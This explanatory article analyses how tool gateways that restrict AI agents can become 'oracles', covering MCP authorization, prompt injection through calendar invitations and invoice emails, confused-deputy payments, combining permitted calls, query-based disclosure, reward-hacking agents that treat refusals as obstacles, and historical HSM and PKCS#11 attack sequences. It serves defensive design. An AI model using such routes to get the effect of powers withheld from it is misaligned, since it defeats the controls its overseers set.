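# When a Guarded Tool Gateway Becomes an Oracle for the AI Agent It Restricts

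## Agents, tools and the services that stand between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database query, a web request, a computer command or a payment. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something, for example by sending an email or writing a file. An agent can leak what it reads or destroy what it can change, so organisations that run agents often put sensitive items, such as passwords, keys, files and open network connections, behind a service that holds them and acts on the agent's requests within rules.

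Such a service is a tool gateway if the agent's tool calls must pass through it and it allows, changes or refuses them. The withheld power is whatever the designer wants the gateway to stop the agent from doing, such as reading a secret or paying any account it chooses. Withholding it is difficult because a gateway must accept some requests to be useful, and those requests have effects. Designers of cryptographic hardware for banks faced this problem before anyone built agents on language models.

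### One request, from the model to the calendar and back

When a user asks an assistant whether Thursday afternoon is free, the program that runs the model has already given it a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, a formal statement of the arguments it takes. The model replies with a short piece of structured text that names a tool, such as one that lists calendar events, and fills in the calendar, start time and end time. This text is a proposal, and nothing happens outside the model until ordinary software turns it into a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, builds its whole analysis around this moment because it is the last one at which a check can prevent the effect. It argues that the model's output should be an input to the authorization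 decision, never the decision itself.

The proposal often uses the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), called it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. When its maintainers released the July version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), they reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main software kits. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) document distinguishes three roles. The host is the application the user runs; it connects to the model, applies security policy and handles the user's consent. Inside the host, each client manages the connection to exactly one server. The server offers tools and does the work, here by contacting the calendar service.

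For the calendar question, the client sends the server a message with the tool's name and arguments, as the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) document describes. The tool gateway can sit between the client and server or form part of the server. It checks the call against its rules, which might let this agent read this user's calendar for the coming month but not create or delete events. It then passes the call on, shortens its date range, or refuses it.

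How precisely a gateway can restrict calls depends on how much of each call it examines. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages sent over the web have carried the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can authorize a call quickly without opening the message body. But a request for the user's own calendar and a request for the director's calendar have the same tool name. Telling them apart requires per-call authorization, which checks each call's actual argument values. A server can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers, though MCP warns developers against doing this with passwords, tokens or personal data, since every intermediary can read them.

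A monitor may also examine the call. Monitors evaluate an agent's actions and may block or report them, often based on a series of steps, whereas a gateway rule checks a single step. Twenty calendar reads in a minute, each for a different colleague, might pass the rules but still trigger a monitor. A monitor withholds the completion of an action it flags as wrong, but only if it can block the action rather than just report it. Surapani and colleagues note that logging after execution supports an audit but cannot undo an irreversible side effect.

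The approved request now needs a credential, because the calendar service only accepts authenticated requests. A credential broker holds passwords, keys or tokens and uses them on an agent's behalf, so that the agent gets the access they provide without seeing them. In this example, the broker adds a token to the outgoing request, and the model never receives the token.

The calendar service checks the token and returns the events. The server packs them into a result, and the gateway may remove fields the agent does not need. The host then places the rest in the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model then tells the user that Thursday is free after three o'clock. The context now also contains event titles and descriptions, some written by people outside the organisation.

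All of this assumes that the agent has no other way to reach the calendar. Many agents can run code, and code with an open network connection can contact a service directly. A sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach, blocks those other routes. The NSA recommends isolating each tool at the operating-system level, explicitly denying access to files and networks that a server does not need, and sending outbound traffic through a proxy that allows only specific addresses and access methods. However, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a sandbox may stop a command that would erase a disk, but it cannot determine whether the user's task justifies sending a particular email.

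### Bearer tokens

The token in the example is most likely a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a security token that anyone who holds it can use in the same ways as any other holder, without having to prove possession of a cryptographic key. The main argument for a broker is that a bearer token in a model's context can leak through any text the model later produces, and anyone who obtains it can then use it.

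The connection between an MCP client and server also relies on bearer tokens. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the client to send its token with every web request, and the server to verify that the issuer meant the token for that server. The server must not accept or pass on any other token. These rules guard against what Jones and Hardt call token redirect, in which an attacker takes a token meant for one service and uses it at another that wrongly accepts it. Under these rules, the server also needs a separate credential for the calendar service behind it.

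Authorization in MCP is optional, so the rules apply only where a developer adopts them. The NSA, using the November 2025 version, found that many implementations omit authentication and that the protocol did not require tokens to expire or rotate. The July 2026 revision tightened the checks on which authority issued a response or credential. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six such refinements and describes them as clarifications of long-established practice.

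A token also sets only broad limits. It carries scopes, which are labels for what its holder may do, such as reading files or sending email. Surapani and colleagues observe that a scope for sending email doesn't specify the recipient or the task. Similarly, a calendar token can limit the agent to reading, but a task-specific limit, such as restricting it to the question about Thursday, has to come from the gateway.

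### Deciding and enforcing

Security engineers distinguish two jobs that a gateway often does in one program. The policy decision point evaluates a request against the rules and returns a decision. The policy enforcement point sits on the request's path and carries out that decision. Either can fail while the other works. The decision point may correctly forbid the agent to delete calendar events, while a second, forgotten tool reaches the calendar by a path with no enforcement point. Or enforcement may work correctly but the rule may be too broad, so the gateway lets the agent read every calendar in the company.

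Surapani and colleagues list six places in an agent system where enforcement can happen. The places differ in which facts the check can use and in what gets past it.

| Place of the check | Facts available | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Calls that reach the tool by another path |
| The agent's runtime | The task, earlier steps, sub-agents | Activity outside that one software framework |
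| A wrapper around the tool | Tool and argument values | Hidden side effects of the tool |
| Tool server or gateway | Object, operation, contents of the token | Misuse visible only from the task or from the origin of the text behind the call |
| Sandbox or operating system | Files, processes, network connections | Misuse inside an application |
| The outside service | Resource and operation | Misuse by anyone acting through the credential's holder |

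A check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce its decisions than a check close to the resource. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. Their recommendation rests on a narrative review, not a measured comparison of the six, but the trade-off follows from the architecture, because the calendar service has no record of the user's question and the model has no control over the network.

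### The reference monitor and two principles from 1975

A tool gateway is an attempt at a reference monitor for tool calls. James Anderson described the reference monitor in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force as a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected object. It must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The sandbox helps with the first two conditions. The third is hard to meet if the gateway uses a second language model to judge calls, because nobody can analyse a language model that completely.

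In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles, two of which recur throughout the work on agents. Under least privilege, every program and user should operate with only the privileges the job requires. Under complete mediation, the system must check that every access to every object is authorized, and designers should distrust shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check.

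For the calendar agent, least privilege means permission to read one calendar, not access to the user's whole account. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle at several levels: which tools are available, whether the current step needs them, what argument values they take, how much data they return, and what rights an agent passes to a sub-agent. The NSA gives an example of overly broad access through the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. Because users had granted blanket access to act on their behalf, malicious or compromised tools could read private repositories and publish the contents in public ones without any single operation exceeding the grant.

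Complete mediation rules out the common practice of having the user approve an account once, before work begins, and then accepting whatever calls follow. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents apply the principle to handles, the short identifiers that a server gives out so that later calls can refer to the same shopping basket or browser window. For servers that authenticate their callers, the documents describe a handle as "a name, not a capability", where a capability is an unforgeable reference that names an object and carries the right to use it. Knowing a basket's identifier therefore doesn't establish a right to use the basket, and the server should check the caller's rights to it on every call.

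### Why an agent makes a request it should not make

The simplest reason is error, as when the agent mistakes next Thursday for this one or chooses the calendar of a colleague with a similar name. Instructions in ordinary language make such mistakes more likely, because a request to "triage these tickets" gives a goal but no limits, and the model has to infer which operations the user had in mind.

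Another is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly follows text in the material it reads as an instruction. Kim and colleagues call it direct when the attacker controls part of the user's input, and indirect when the attacker plants the text in outside material such as a web page or document. A calendar is exposed to the indirect form because anyone who can send an invitation can write an event description. Surapani and colleagues trace a case in which a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The main agent delegates to a finance sub-agent and drops the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential, authenticates its caller correctly and executes the order. Surapani and colleagues class this as a confused deputy, a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its rights.

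The agent may also have aims of its own. Developers train agents on a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a system can learn to score well on the stand-in while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent with a strong learned tendency to finish tasks might treat a refusal as another obstacle. Surapani and colleagues conclude from the research on reward hacking that an agent's internal objective is not a reliable guide to what its user has authorized, so the boundary belongs outside the component that training optimizes. They assume only that language models are unreliable judges of their own authority, not that the models are malicious.

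A gateway's guarantee should hold in all three cases, partly because the message can be the same in each. A call to delete every event in a calendar contains the same tool name and arguments whether it results from a mistake, an instruction injected through a stranger's invitation, or an aim the agent has learned. Some designs record which documents influenced a call, which helps against injection but not against honest mistakes. Training models to rank a user's instructions above text in documents can also reduce the number of bad requests, but it doesn't limit what the remaining ones can do.

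The causes also differ in persistence. An error produces a stray request, which a good rule will probably catch. Whoever writes an injected instruction chooses the request for its effect. An agent that pursues an aim can try many requests and adjust each one to the last answer. A rule that works well against stray errors may therefore fail against a search, and the designer cannot know in advance which the gateway will face. The safer guarantee is that no sequence of requests the agent can send will give it the withheld power. Stricter rules also refuse more legitimate calls, and Surapani and colleagues want evaluations to count false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

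In the calendar example, the easy half of such a guarantee is keeping the token secret. The broker keeps it out of the model's context, and no sequence of calendar questions will reveal it, provided that no answer contains it. Limiting what the agent can do with the token is harder, because every accepted request uses it. If the rules allow any request to the calendar service, the agent can read, change and delete whatever the token allows without holding it. The gateway has then become an oracle, a service whose answers or actions give the caller a result it could not produce alone. Narrower rules reduce what the agent can do with each call, but the agent can still combine calls. Reading a sensitive file and sending an email may each be allowed, yet together they let the agent leak the file.

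## What it means to get the effect of a withheld power

Whether an oracle defeats the gateway's purpose depends on what the designer wanted to withhold. In the calendar example, that could be the token itself or the changes the token makes possible.

### Oracles in logic and cryptography

Alan Turing, in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), imagined a machine with "some unspecified means", which he called an oracle, of settling a class of mathematical questions that no ordinary machine can settle in general. The machine follows its instructions until it reaches a special state, submits a formula to the oracle, receives one of two answers, and continues along a path that depends on the answer. The machine uses only the oracle's answers, and Turing did not describe how the oracle works, except to say that it cannot be a machine.

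A caller can use answers to one kind of question to solve a different problem, which logicians call a reduction. The caller may consult the oracle many times and choose each question based on earlier answers, so a list of the questions an oracle accepts does not show what its callers can work out. The extra power still has limits, since Turing proved that no machine with an oracle can decide a certain question about the behaviour of machines with that same oracle.

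Cryptographers use the word "oracle" for a person or program that applies a secret key on request. A digital signature is a value computed from a message and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. In *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) considered an attacker who can obtain signatures on messages of its choice, picking each one after seeing the previous signatures. They said such an attacker uses the signer as "an oracle" and thought the situation natural, since a notary must sign more or less any document a client brings. This oracle is an ordinary program, and the caller could do the same computation if it had the key. In *Robustness principles for public key protocols*, Anderson and Needham (1995) gave this rule to anyone who signs or decrypts data: "never let yourself be used as an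 oracle by your opponent".

### When a gateway is an oracle

A gateway is an oracle for a withheld power if it accepts every request in some sequence that gives the agent a result the designer meant to deny and the agent could not produce alone. The agent may choose each request after seeing the previous answer, and it may do its own computation between requests. The gateway is an oracle even if no agent has yet found the sequence.

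The definition has to include the designer's intention. If the gateway's rules were the only statement of the policy, no accepted request could violate it. The designer therefore needs to describe the withheld power separately, preferably in terms of outcomes. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a framework for measuring what agent systems can bring about, specifies each outcome by a protected target, the conditions, and a test of completion. In its banking example, the outcome is that compensation reaches a client's account. Requesting and approving the payment only contribute to that outcome.

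The agent gets the full effect of a withheld power if it can bring about any result the power covers. The effect is partial if the agent can bring about only some of those results, can do so only slowly, or can learn facts about a secret without obtaining it. The effect is intended if the designer meant the agent to have it, in which case the gateway is working correctly. Similarly, Goldwasser and colleagues do not count a signature as a forgery if the real signer produced it at the attacker's request.

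They also rank the ways an attacker can succeed. The worst is a total break, in which the attacker computes the secret key. Next is universal forgery, in which the attacker finds another procedure that produces equally valid signatures. In selective forgery, the attacker forges a signature on one message chosen in advance, and in existential forgery, on at least one message, which may be meaningless. Preventing existential forgery is the most useful thing to prove because it rules out all the others. Similarly, for a payment gateway, "no payment to an account outside this list" is a stronger guarantee than "no harmful payment", and it is easier to check because nobody has to judge whether a payment is harmful.

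### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (2006), Mark Miller's doctoral thesis on how programs that distrust each other can cooperate, distinguishes two things that "access" usually covers. A program's permissions are what it may do to the objects it can reach directly, while its authority is every effect it can cause, including through other programs.

In Miller's example, a program called Bob has no permission to write to the file that lists a Unix system's user accounts. A second program, Alice, has that permission. Bob may send messages to Alice, and Alice writes whatever text Bob asks for. Bob therefore has the authority to write to the file, although no permission table gives Bob access to it. This authority results from Bob's permission to talk to Alice, Alice's permission to write to the file, and Alice's behaviour, which a permission table does not record.

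If Bob is an agent and Alice is a tool gateway, the agent's list of permissions may contain a single entry, the right to call the gateway. An auditor who reads only that list will greatly underestimate what the agent can do. Miller classifies every estimate based on permissions alone as "unsafe", because it can approve an arrangement that gives Bob indirect access. The safe estimates concern authority, and they form a chain:

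EA ⊆ BA ⊆ TA

Here EA is the authority Bob will eventually have, which is intractable to calculate because it depends on what programs do. Under some rules for changing permissions, even which permissions a program might gain is undecidable. TA is an upper bound based only on which programs can reach which others, so it includes anything Alice is able to do for Bob. BA is a tighter upper bound that accounts for the known behaviour of some programs, such as Alice. If a forbidden access is missing from BA, it is also missing from EA.

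No gateway that holds a dangerous right is acceptable under the loosest bound, TA, however strict its rules. The case for any particular gateway therefore depends on BA, which depends on how well the designer knows the gateway's behaviour. Fixed rules that a person can analyse give a useful bound. If a language model decides which calls to accept, its behaviour is much harder to bound, and a careful designer has to move back towards TA. Miller defined these terms informally. Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues proposed formal versions for a small model programming language in *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016).

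Miller also points out that Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege could mean least permission or least authority. An agent whose only permission is to call a gateway that will run any command satisfies the first reading but badly fails the second.

Chen and colleagues studied 13 configurations of three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. They drew up a list of 599 outcomes and worked out which of them each configuration could produce. In one, for example, the agent reads stored credentials, and in another it deletes a file that lies beyond its own working folder. OpenCode has a Build mode for working and a Plan mode that restricts the main agent's file-editing tool. Both modes can produce the same 537 outcomes without the user's approval, because Plan still allows shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and can delegate to other agents that have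 a shell. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of outcomes falls from 552 to 76.

In Codex, Full Access mode reaches 599 outcomes, only two more than the modes that ask for approval. But in the approval modes, 279 outcomes need a second participant, either the user or a reviewing model, and in Full Access the agent can produce all of them alone. The name of a mode, or a restriction on one tool, is therefore a poor guide to authority. These figures describe what is possible under each configuration, not how often agents do it, and they depend on which 599 outcomes the researchers chose.

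### Holding, using and learning

Withheld powers often involve a secret, and an agent can benefit from a secret without having a copy of it. The table uses a signing key as its example.

| | What the agent has | What the gateway still controls | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding | A copy of the key, or something that works as well | Nothing the agent does with the copy | Replace the key and tell everyone who relies on it |
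| Using | Signatures on the messages it submits | Which messages, and how many | Cut off access, though existing signatures remain valid |
| Learning | Facts about the key, such as whether a guess is right | Which further facts the agent can obtain | Replace the key, so that the facts no longer matter |

"Something that works as well" belongs in the first row for the same reason that universal forgery ranks so close to a total break. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026), a credential broker for agents, is likewise designed to keep both the secret and any functional equivalent, such as a replayable session token, from the agent.

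An agent can acquire a withheld power by learning information. Miller observes that knowledge limits access to data, whereas permission limits access to an object such as a file. A private key is a number, so anyone who can work out the number has the key, and no gateway can take it back.

Special hardware can very effectively prevent an agent from holding a key, because the key never leaves the device, but it does not by itself limit how the agent uses the key. The design in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) therefore combines hardware-held keys with a separate scope for each service, limited mandates that a person signs, and human approval of individual actions.

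### Three routes to the effect

An agent can combine permitted commands to get an effect that none of them has alone. If it may copy files into a folder and may publish that folder, it can publish any file it can copy. Similarly, in the basic form of RSA, a widely used signature method, multiplying the signatures on two numbers gives a valid signature on their product, even if the signer never saw that product. Designers dealt with this by requiring each message to contain redundant content, such as a long checksum, which a product of two messages is very unlikely to have. Published flaws in hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices in which banks keep keys, also came from combining commands. For agents, Surapani and colleagues list aggregation bounds, which limit the combined effect of several permitted calls, among the main unsolved problems in authorization.

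**The service applies its own rights to the caller's choice.** An agent that isn't allowed to open the payroll folder asks a printing service to print a payroll file, and the service opens the file with its own account. The service's rights and the operation are legitimate, but the agent that chose the file had no right to it. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents themselves, so putting a gateway behind an agent adds a second place where it can happen. An outsider influences the agent, and the agent's request then directs the gateway, which may have rights that neither the outsider nor the agent has.

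**The answers disclose information.** An agent that may ask only whether a colleague is free at a given time can ask about every half-hour of the week and reconstruct the colleague's timetable. In the worst case, the answers disclose the secret used to produce them. Michael Rabin's 1979 signature scheme signed a number by finding its square root modulo the product of two secret primes. A number can have several such roots, and certain pairs of them reveal the primes. As Goldwasser and colleagues recount, Rabin noticed that an attacker could choose messages so that the signer's correct answer supplied the second root of such a pair. He suggested that the signer add random material to each message before signing, so that no caller could dictate the exact number being signed.

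The routes need different remedies. To address combination, the designer has to examine the whole set of commands or keep track of earlier calls. A service that uses its own rights has to check the caller's rights to the thing the caller named. Disclosure requires limits on the answers, which an access rule that checks only requests does not provide.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent can get the company's signature on any message it submits. If the designer wanted only to keep the agent from copying the key, the service may succeed completely. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a scheme in which, assuming that factoring large numbers is hard, even an attacker who obtains signatures on many messages of its choice cannot feasibly forge a signature on another. But if the designer wanted to stop the agent from committing the company to contracts, the agent still has the full effect of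 the withheld power, because it can have any contract signed by asking. The proof offers no protection here because the agent doesn't need to forge anything. The company does keep a record of the requests and the ability to shut the service down, which it would not have if the agent held the key.

Jin and colleagues decided against a signing service for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, because limits on how the agent could use the signatures would be hard to enforce. Instead, their broker runs a narrowly defined remote command itself and returns the output.

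Suppose the service signs only a fixed form, such as a payment order to a supplier on an approved list for less than a set amount. The agent then gets only the intended effect if two conditions hold. First, the fields the agent fills in must not let it express anything the designer withheld. A free payee field, for example, would let the agent pay anyone. Second, no other system may interpret the same signature as meaning something else. Anderson and Needham cite a case in which the same key was used for signatures and for an identification protocol, which made the identification protocol an oracle for signatures. Their remedies are to use separate keys for separate purposes and to label each piece of data explicitly.

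Even a well-designed form does not establish that a particular payment belongs to the agent's task. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) proposes recording the user's exact request before the agent reads any outside material and cryptographically binding that record to the session. An instruction hidden in a document then cannot alter the record of what the user asked for. A person or program still has to decide whether a request in ordinary language covers a particular signature.

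Suppose an agent cannot open a personnel file but can ask a service to summarize it. A short summary gives away very little if the designer wanted to withhold only the exact wording. But if the designer wanted to withhold the contents, even the first summary gives the agent part of the effect of reading the file. The summary's length is a bad measure of the damage, since one sentence can contain the salary that the designer meant to protect. If the agent can also ask its own questions, each answer adds to the last, and together they may give it nearly the full effect of reading the file. A policy that allows summaries is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies which facts the agent may learn.

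A service might limit an agent to ten calls a day. How much this quota helps depends on what one call can do. If each call makes a payment, the quota limits the loss only if the payment amounts are limited too. If each call discloses information by returning one of m possible answers, q calls can distinguish at most m^q possibilities. Ten yes-or-no answers a day therefore yield at most ten bits, so an agent needs at least 13 days to determine a random 128-bit key with certainty from those answers alone.

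The bound can be far from what actually happens. For a four-digit code, a service that only confirms or rejects complete guesses could take up to 1,000 days to reveal the code. A service that also indicates whether the code is higher or lower than the guess would reveal it within 14 calls, or two days. The designer also has to decide whose calls to count. Chen and colleagues found that helper agents started by a coding agent can have the same authority as the original. If each agent has its own quota, ten helpers could therefore make a hundred more calls a day. A quota attached to the secret or the account avoids this problem.

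### Bypasses, stolen credentials and software bugs

In a plain bypass, the agent reaches the protected thing by a path the gateway does not check, such as an open network connection, so the gateway's log contains no trace of the access. When an agent uses the gateway as an oracle, the log contains every step, each marked as allowed. Complete mediation closes bypasses but not oracles, because an oracle's requests already pass the gateway's check. Whether something is a bypass or an oracle sometimes depends on what the gateway checks. Changing a file through OpenCode's shell is a bypass if the gateway checks only the editing tool, but an oracle effect if it checks every tool call and allows the shell commands.

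Someone who steals a credential can bypass the gateway by using the credential elsewhere. An oracle can lead to such a theft, as in Rabin's scheme, but an agent may have little reason to steal anything if the gateway already carries out its requests. Theft and oracle use also require different defences. Jin and colleagues tie each of the broker's handles to one session and one channel, so a copied handle is useless anywhere else. This does not stop the right agent from sending a request through the right channel for a harmful purpose.

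An oracle can exist in a program that follows its specification exactly. An ordinary bug is a departure from the specification, such as a gateway misreading a date and returning last year's events, and a programmer can fix it without changing what the gateway is supposed to do. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), describe a similar flaw in ordinary operating systems, where a game of Solitaire runs with all the user's authority and could search the user's email without breaking any rule. They write that such flaws "are not bugs in the usual sense", because each system works as specified. Testing a gateway against its specification will therefore miss an oracle. To remove it, the designer has to change which requests the gateway accepts or what it returns, and some legitimate users may depend on both.

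## How permitted commands added up to a forbidden one in hardware security modules

The best-documented flaws of this kind come from the hardware security modules (HSMs) in which banks keep their keys. Programs outside an HSM can use the keys only through a fixed set of commands, called a security API (application programming interface). Like a tool gateway, a security API does useful work with a secret for callers who must not obtain it. Its commands are defined precisely enough that researchers could trace how particular combinations broke the security and what would have stopped them.

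### Keys that staff could use but not read

Cash machines brought cryptography into wide use outside armies and embassies. After criminals forged cards for the early machines, IBM developed a system, launched in 1977, in which a bank computes each customer's PIN by encrypting the account number under a secret PIN derivation key. Anyone who holds that key can compute every customer's PIN. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) recounts that designers worried that access controls in the bank's software would still let many of its programmers and operators get the key. Manufacturers therefore moved the keys into hardware whose memory lost power when anyone opened the case, and they limited what a program could do with the keys.

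In the 1980s, Visa wanted its member banks to accept each other's customers at their cash machines, which meant a dishonest employee at one bank could cause losses at another. Visa therefore added a requirement that no single employee of any bank in the network should learn any customer's PIN. The Visa Security Module, which many manufacturers copied, was supposed to enforce this.

These devices had too little protected memory for all the keys a bank needed. Each module kept a few master keys inside and returned every other key to the bank's computer, encrypted under one of them. To use a key, a program sent the encrypted key to the module together with the data. Each type of key had its own master key, and the type determined which commands accepted it. Staff thus handled keys every day without being able to read them. The flaws arose because staff could also choose which encrypted key to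 send to which command.

Bond and Anderson argue that a caller can break the designer's policy by giving a module valid commands "in an unexpected sequence". Until then, researchers had mostly verified protocols of three to five messages, and software engineers had checked whether a program matched its specification. Neither had asked whether a set of dozens or hundreds of correct commands was safe as a whole.

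### A key share combined with itself

When a bank brought a new cash machine online, the bank's security module generated two or more shares of a key and printed each one in a sealed envelope. Different people carried the envelopes to the machine, which combined the shares by exclusive-or (XOR), an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. No single courier knew the key. The bank's computer needed the same key, so the module had a command that combined two encrypted shares and returned the encrypted result.

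That command accepted the same share twice. Any value combined with itself by XOR gives zero:

k ⊕ k = 0

The result was a key of all zeroes, which the module treated as secret although everyone knew its value. The module also had a command that encrypted the PIN derivation key under a cash machine's key, so that the machine could check PINs when the network was down. A programmer could run that command with the all-zero key in place of the cash machine's key, then decrypt the output to recover the PIN derivation key.

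A test for identical shares would prevent only this case. Bond and Anderson conclude more broadly that anyone who combines keys using an operation with simple arithmetic properties must check every command that depends on it for side effects of those properties. For importing key shares, they suggest combining the shares with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its inputs so that altering a share changes the key unpredictably. However, this method cannot split an existing key, because nobody can calculate the shares backwards from the key.

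The IBM 4758, a later and much more versatile module, also had a weakness involving XOR. It recorded a key's type by XORing a type code with the master key, and a person who held one share of a transport key could alter that share to change the type of the keys imported under it. IBM responded to a draft of the paper by suggesting that banks test keys on import. Bond and Anderson objected that a separate test is easy to defeat, since the last shareholder can produce two keys, submit the correct one for testing and use the other. The test has to be part of the operation that makes the key usable. They cite as good practice the procedure for some copies of the Visa module, in which three officials enter their shares at the device and the key becomes usable only if it matches a check value printed with the shares.

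### One key type for two purposes

The Visa module distinguished nine types of key, but it put cash-machine master keys and PIN derivation keys in the same type. A cash-machine master key encrypts other keys so that the bank can send them out safely, while a PIN derivation key encrypts account numbers to produce PINs.

Two other commands made this shared type exploitable. One let a program enter any value it chose as a communications key. Designers considered this harmless because such keys only authenticate messages whose contents are not secret. The other re-encrypted a communications key under any cash-machine master key, for delivery to the machine. Because the module gave PIN derivation keys and cash-machine master keys the same type, a program could combine the two commands to encrypt its chosen value under the PIN derivation key. If the value was an account number, the module returned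 the customer's PIN.

Encrypted data is usually safe to hand out, and the designers assumed it was here too, but the encrypted value was itself the secret. A separate type for PIN derivation keys would have fixed the flaw.

Bond and Anderson found the first flaw by inspection, but they used a program to find this one. The program listed how each command converts one kind of key or data into another, worked out everything that chains of commands could produce, and searched the results for undesirable properties. A designer could have run the same analysis before releasing the module.

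Repeating a permitted command many times can also expose keys. Many modules of the time used DES, a cipher whose keys take about 2^55 attempts to find by trial. The Visa module set no limit on generating keys, and knowing any one key of a type was often enough to expose the others. Someone who obtained 2^16 (65,536) keys of one type could find one of them in about 2^39 attempts, a few days' work for a home computer in 2001. This affected eight of the nine key types. Limiting key generation or requiring special authorization for it would have made the search harder, but the lasting remedy is a longer key.

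Manufacturers can also limit how many other keys are exposed when one is lost. The Prism module, used for prepaid electricity meters, ties each key to the numbered storage slot of the key above it, so losing a key exposes only the keys directly below it. But the module's limited number of slots makes the scheme hard to extend to a large system.

### One key that could wrap and decrypt

The bank modules had specialised commands, whereas PKCS#11 is a general interface to cryptographic devices, from smart cards to HSMs. It was first proposed in 1995, and the standards body OASIS now maintains it. A program refers to each key by a handle, which does not disclose the key. Each key has attributes that control its use. A key marked sensitive must never leave the device in readable form, but if it is also marked extractable, it may leave encrypted under another key, which engineers call wrapping.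 Organisations need wrapping to back up keys and share them between devices.

Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS #11*, pointed out that a program could set these attributes independently, so one key could have permission both to wrap other keys and to decrypt data. Focardi and Luccio (2021), in *A Formally Verified Configuration for Hardware Security Modules in the Cloud*, write the consequence in two lines:

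Wrap(a₁, a₂) → c

Decrypt(c, a₂) → k₁

Here a₁ is the handle of the sensitive key k₁, and a₂ is the handle of a second key that is allowed to wrap keys and decrypt data. The first line exports k₁ in encrypted form as c. The second line decrypts c and returns k₁ to the caller. Neither call violates the attributes of either key. The attack works because nothing in c marks its contents as a key, so the device decrypts it like any other message.

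The natural fix is to forbid any key from having permission both to wrap and to decrypt. Clulow recommends this but calls it a partial fix, because a wrapped key doesn't include a record of its permitted uses. A caller can import the same wrapped key twice, once for wrapping and once for decrypting, and neither copy breaks the rule. Focardi and Luccio add that attributes can change over time, so a key may lose one permission before it gains the other. The two imported copies can even be on different devices that share a key, where neither device can detect the conflict. A gateway that keeps a record of its own earlier calls has the same limitation if its caller can also use another gateway.

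Clulow found related gaps in how PKCS#11 establishes trust. A device would wrap a key under any public key the caller supplied, without checking that the public key's owner had a right to receive anything. It would also import a wrapped key without evidence of who had made it.

All these flaws require the target key to be extractable, so they did not contradict the designers' assurance about keys that may never leave the device. Commands that derive new keys from an existing one, for example by XORing it with data the caller chooses, did contradict it. Even if an attribute forbade exporting the original key, a caller could use these commands to produce families of closely related keys, which are much easier to search for than a single key.

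### Seventeen tokens on the market

A flaw in a standard may not appear in products, because manufacturers can add restrictions. In *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (2010), Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel tested real devices for such flaws with a tool called Tookan. It probes a device to find which functions it supports and builds a model of them. A model checker, a program that searches the possible states of a model, then looks for a sequence of commands that reveals a protected key. Tookan tries any such sequence on the real device. Of 17 commercially available tokens, 9 were vulnerable, and the other 8 had severely restricted functions.

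The Venice research group secgroup, which publishes the detailed results, reports that every device that could wrap sensitive keys was open to attack, and that the others avoided attacks by leaving this function out. No token in the sample could therefore both make encrypted backups of sensitive keys and keep those keys secret.

Not all the failures came from combined commands. The group's results page, which it continued to update, lists 18 commercial USB tokens and smart cards, of which 10 had flaws. In seven of these, the first flaw that Tookan found was an ordinary bug. Six devices returned the value of a sensitive key when asked, which the standard forbids, and the seventh did the same with keys marked as unextractable. In the other three, the first flaw was a conflict between wrapping and decrypting. The count of vulnerable devices is good evidence that manufacturers implemented the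 standard badly, but it overstates how often permitted commands were the only problem.

Making a token safe may not always require giving up this much function. The same researchers devised a secure configuration that needed no new cryptographic mechanism and implemented it in a software simulator of a token. Removing wrapping was the easier way to make a token safe because it required no analysis of how wrapping interacted with everything else.

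### Two added commands in the IBM 4758

The IBM 4758 came with about 150 commands, which supported many kinds of banking application and remained compatible with older modules. Roger Needham called this sort of growth "the inevitable evolution of the Swiss army knife". Version 2.5 of the command set added two more, one for sending keys to chip cards and one for sending PINs.

Card manufacturers use different message formats, so IBM made the new commands flexible. The caller supplies a message template of up to 4,096 bytes and a position within it. The module inserts the secret at that position, encrypts the whole message and returns the result. *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) argued that the two commands broke the module's security policy.

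The caller writes everything in the message except the inserted secret, so the caller can obtain encryptions of its own text under a key meant only for the module's messages to cards. The researchers call this an encryption oracle. Someone could use it to forge a message that delivers a key of their choice, and the card would accept the message as genuine.

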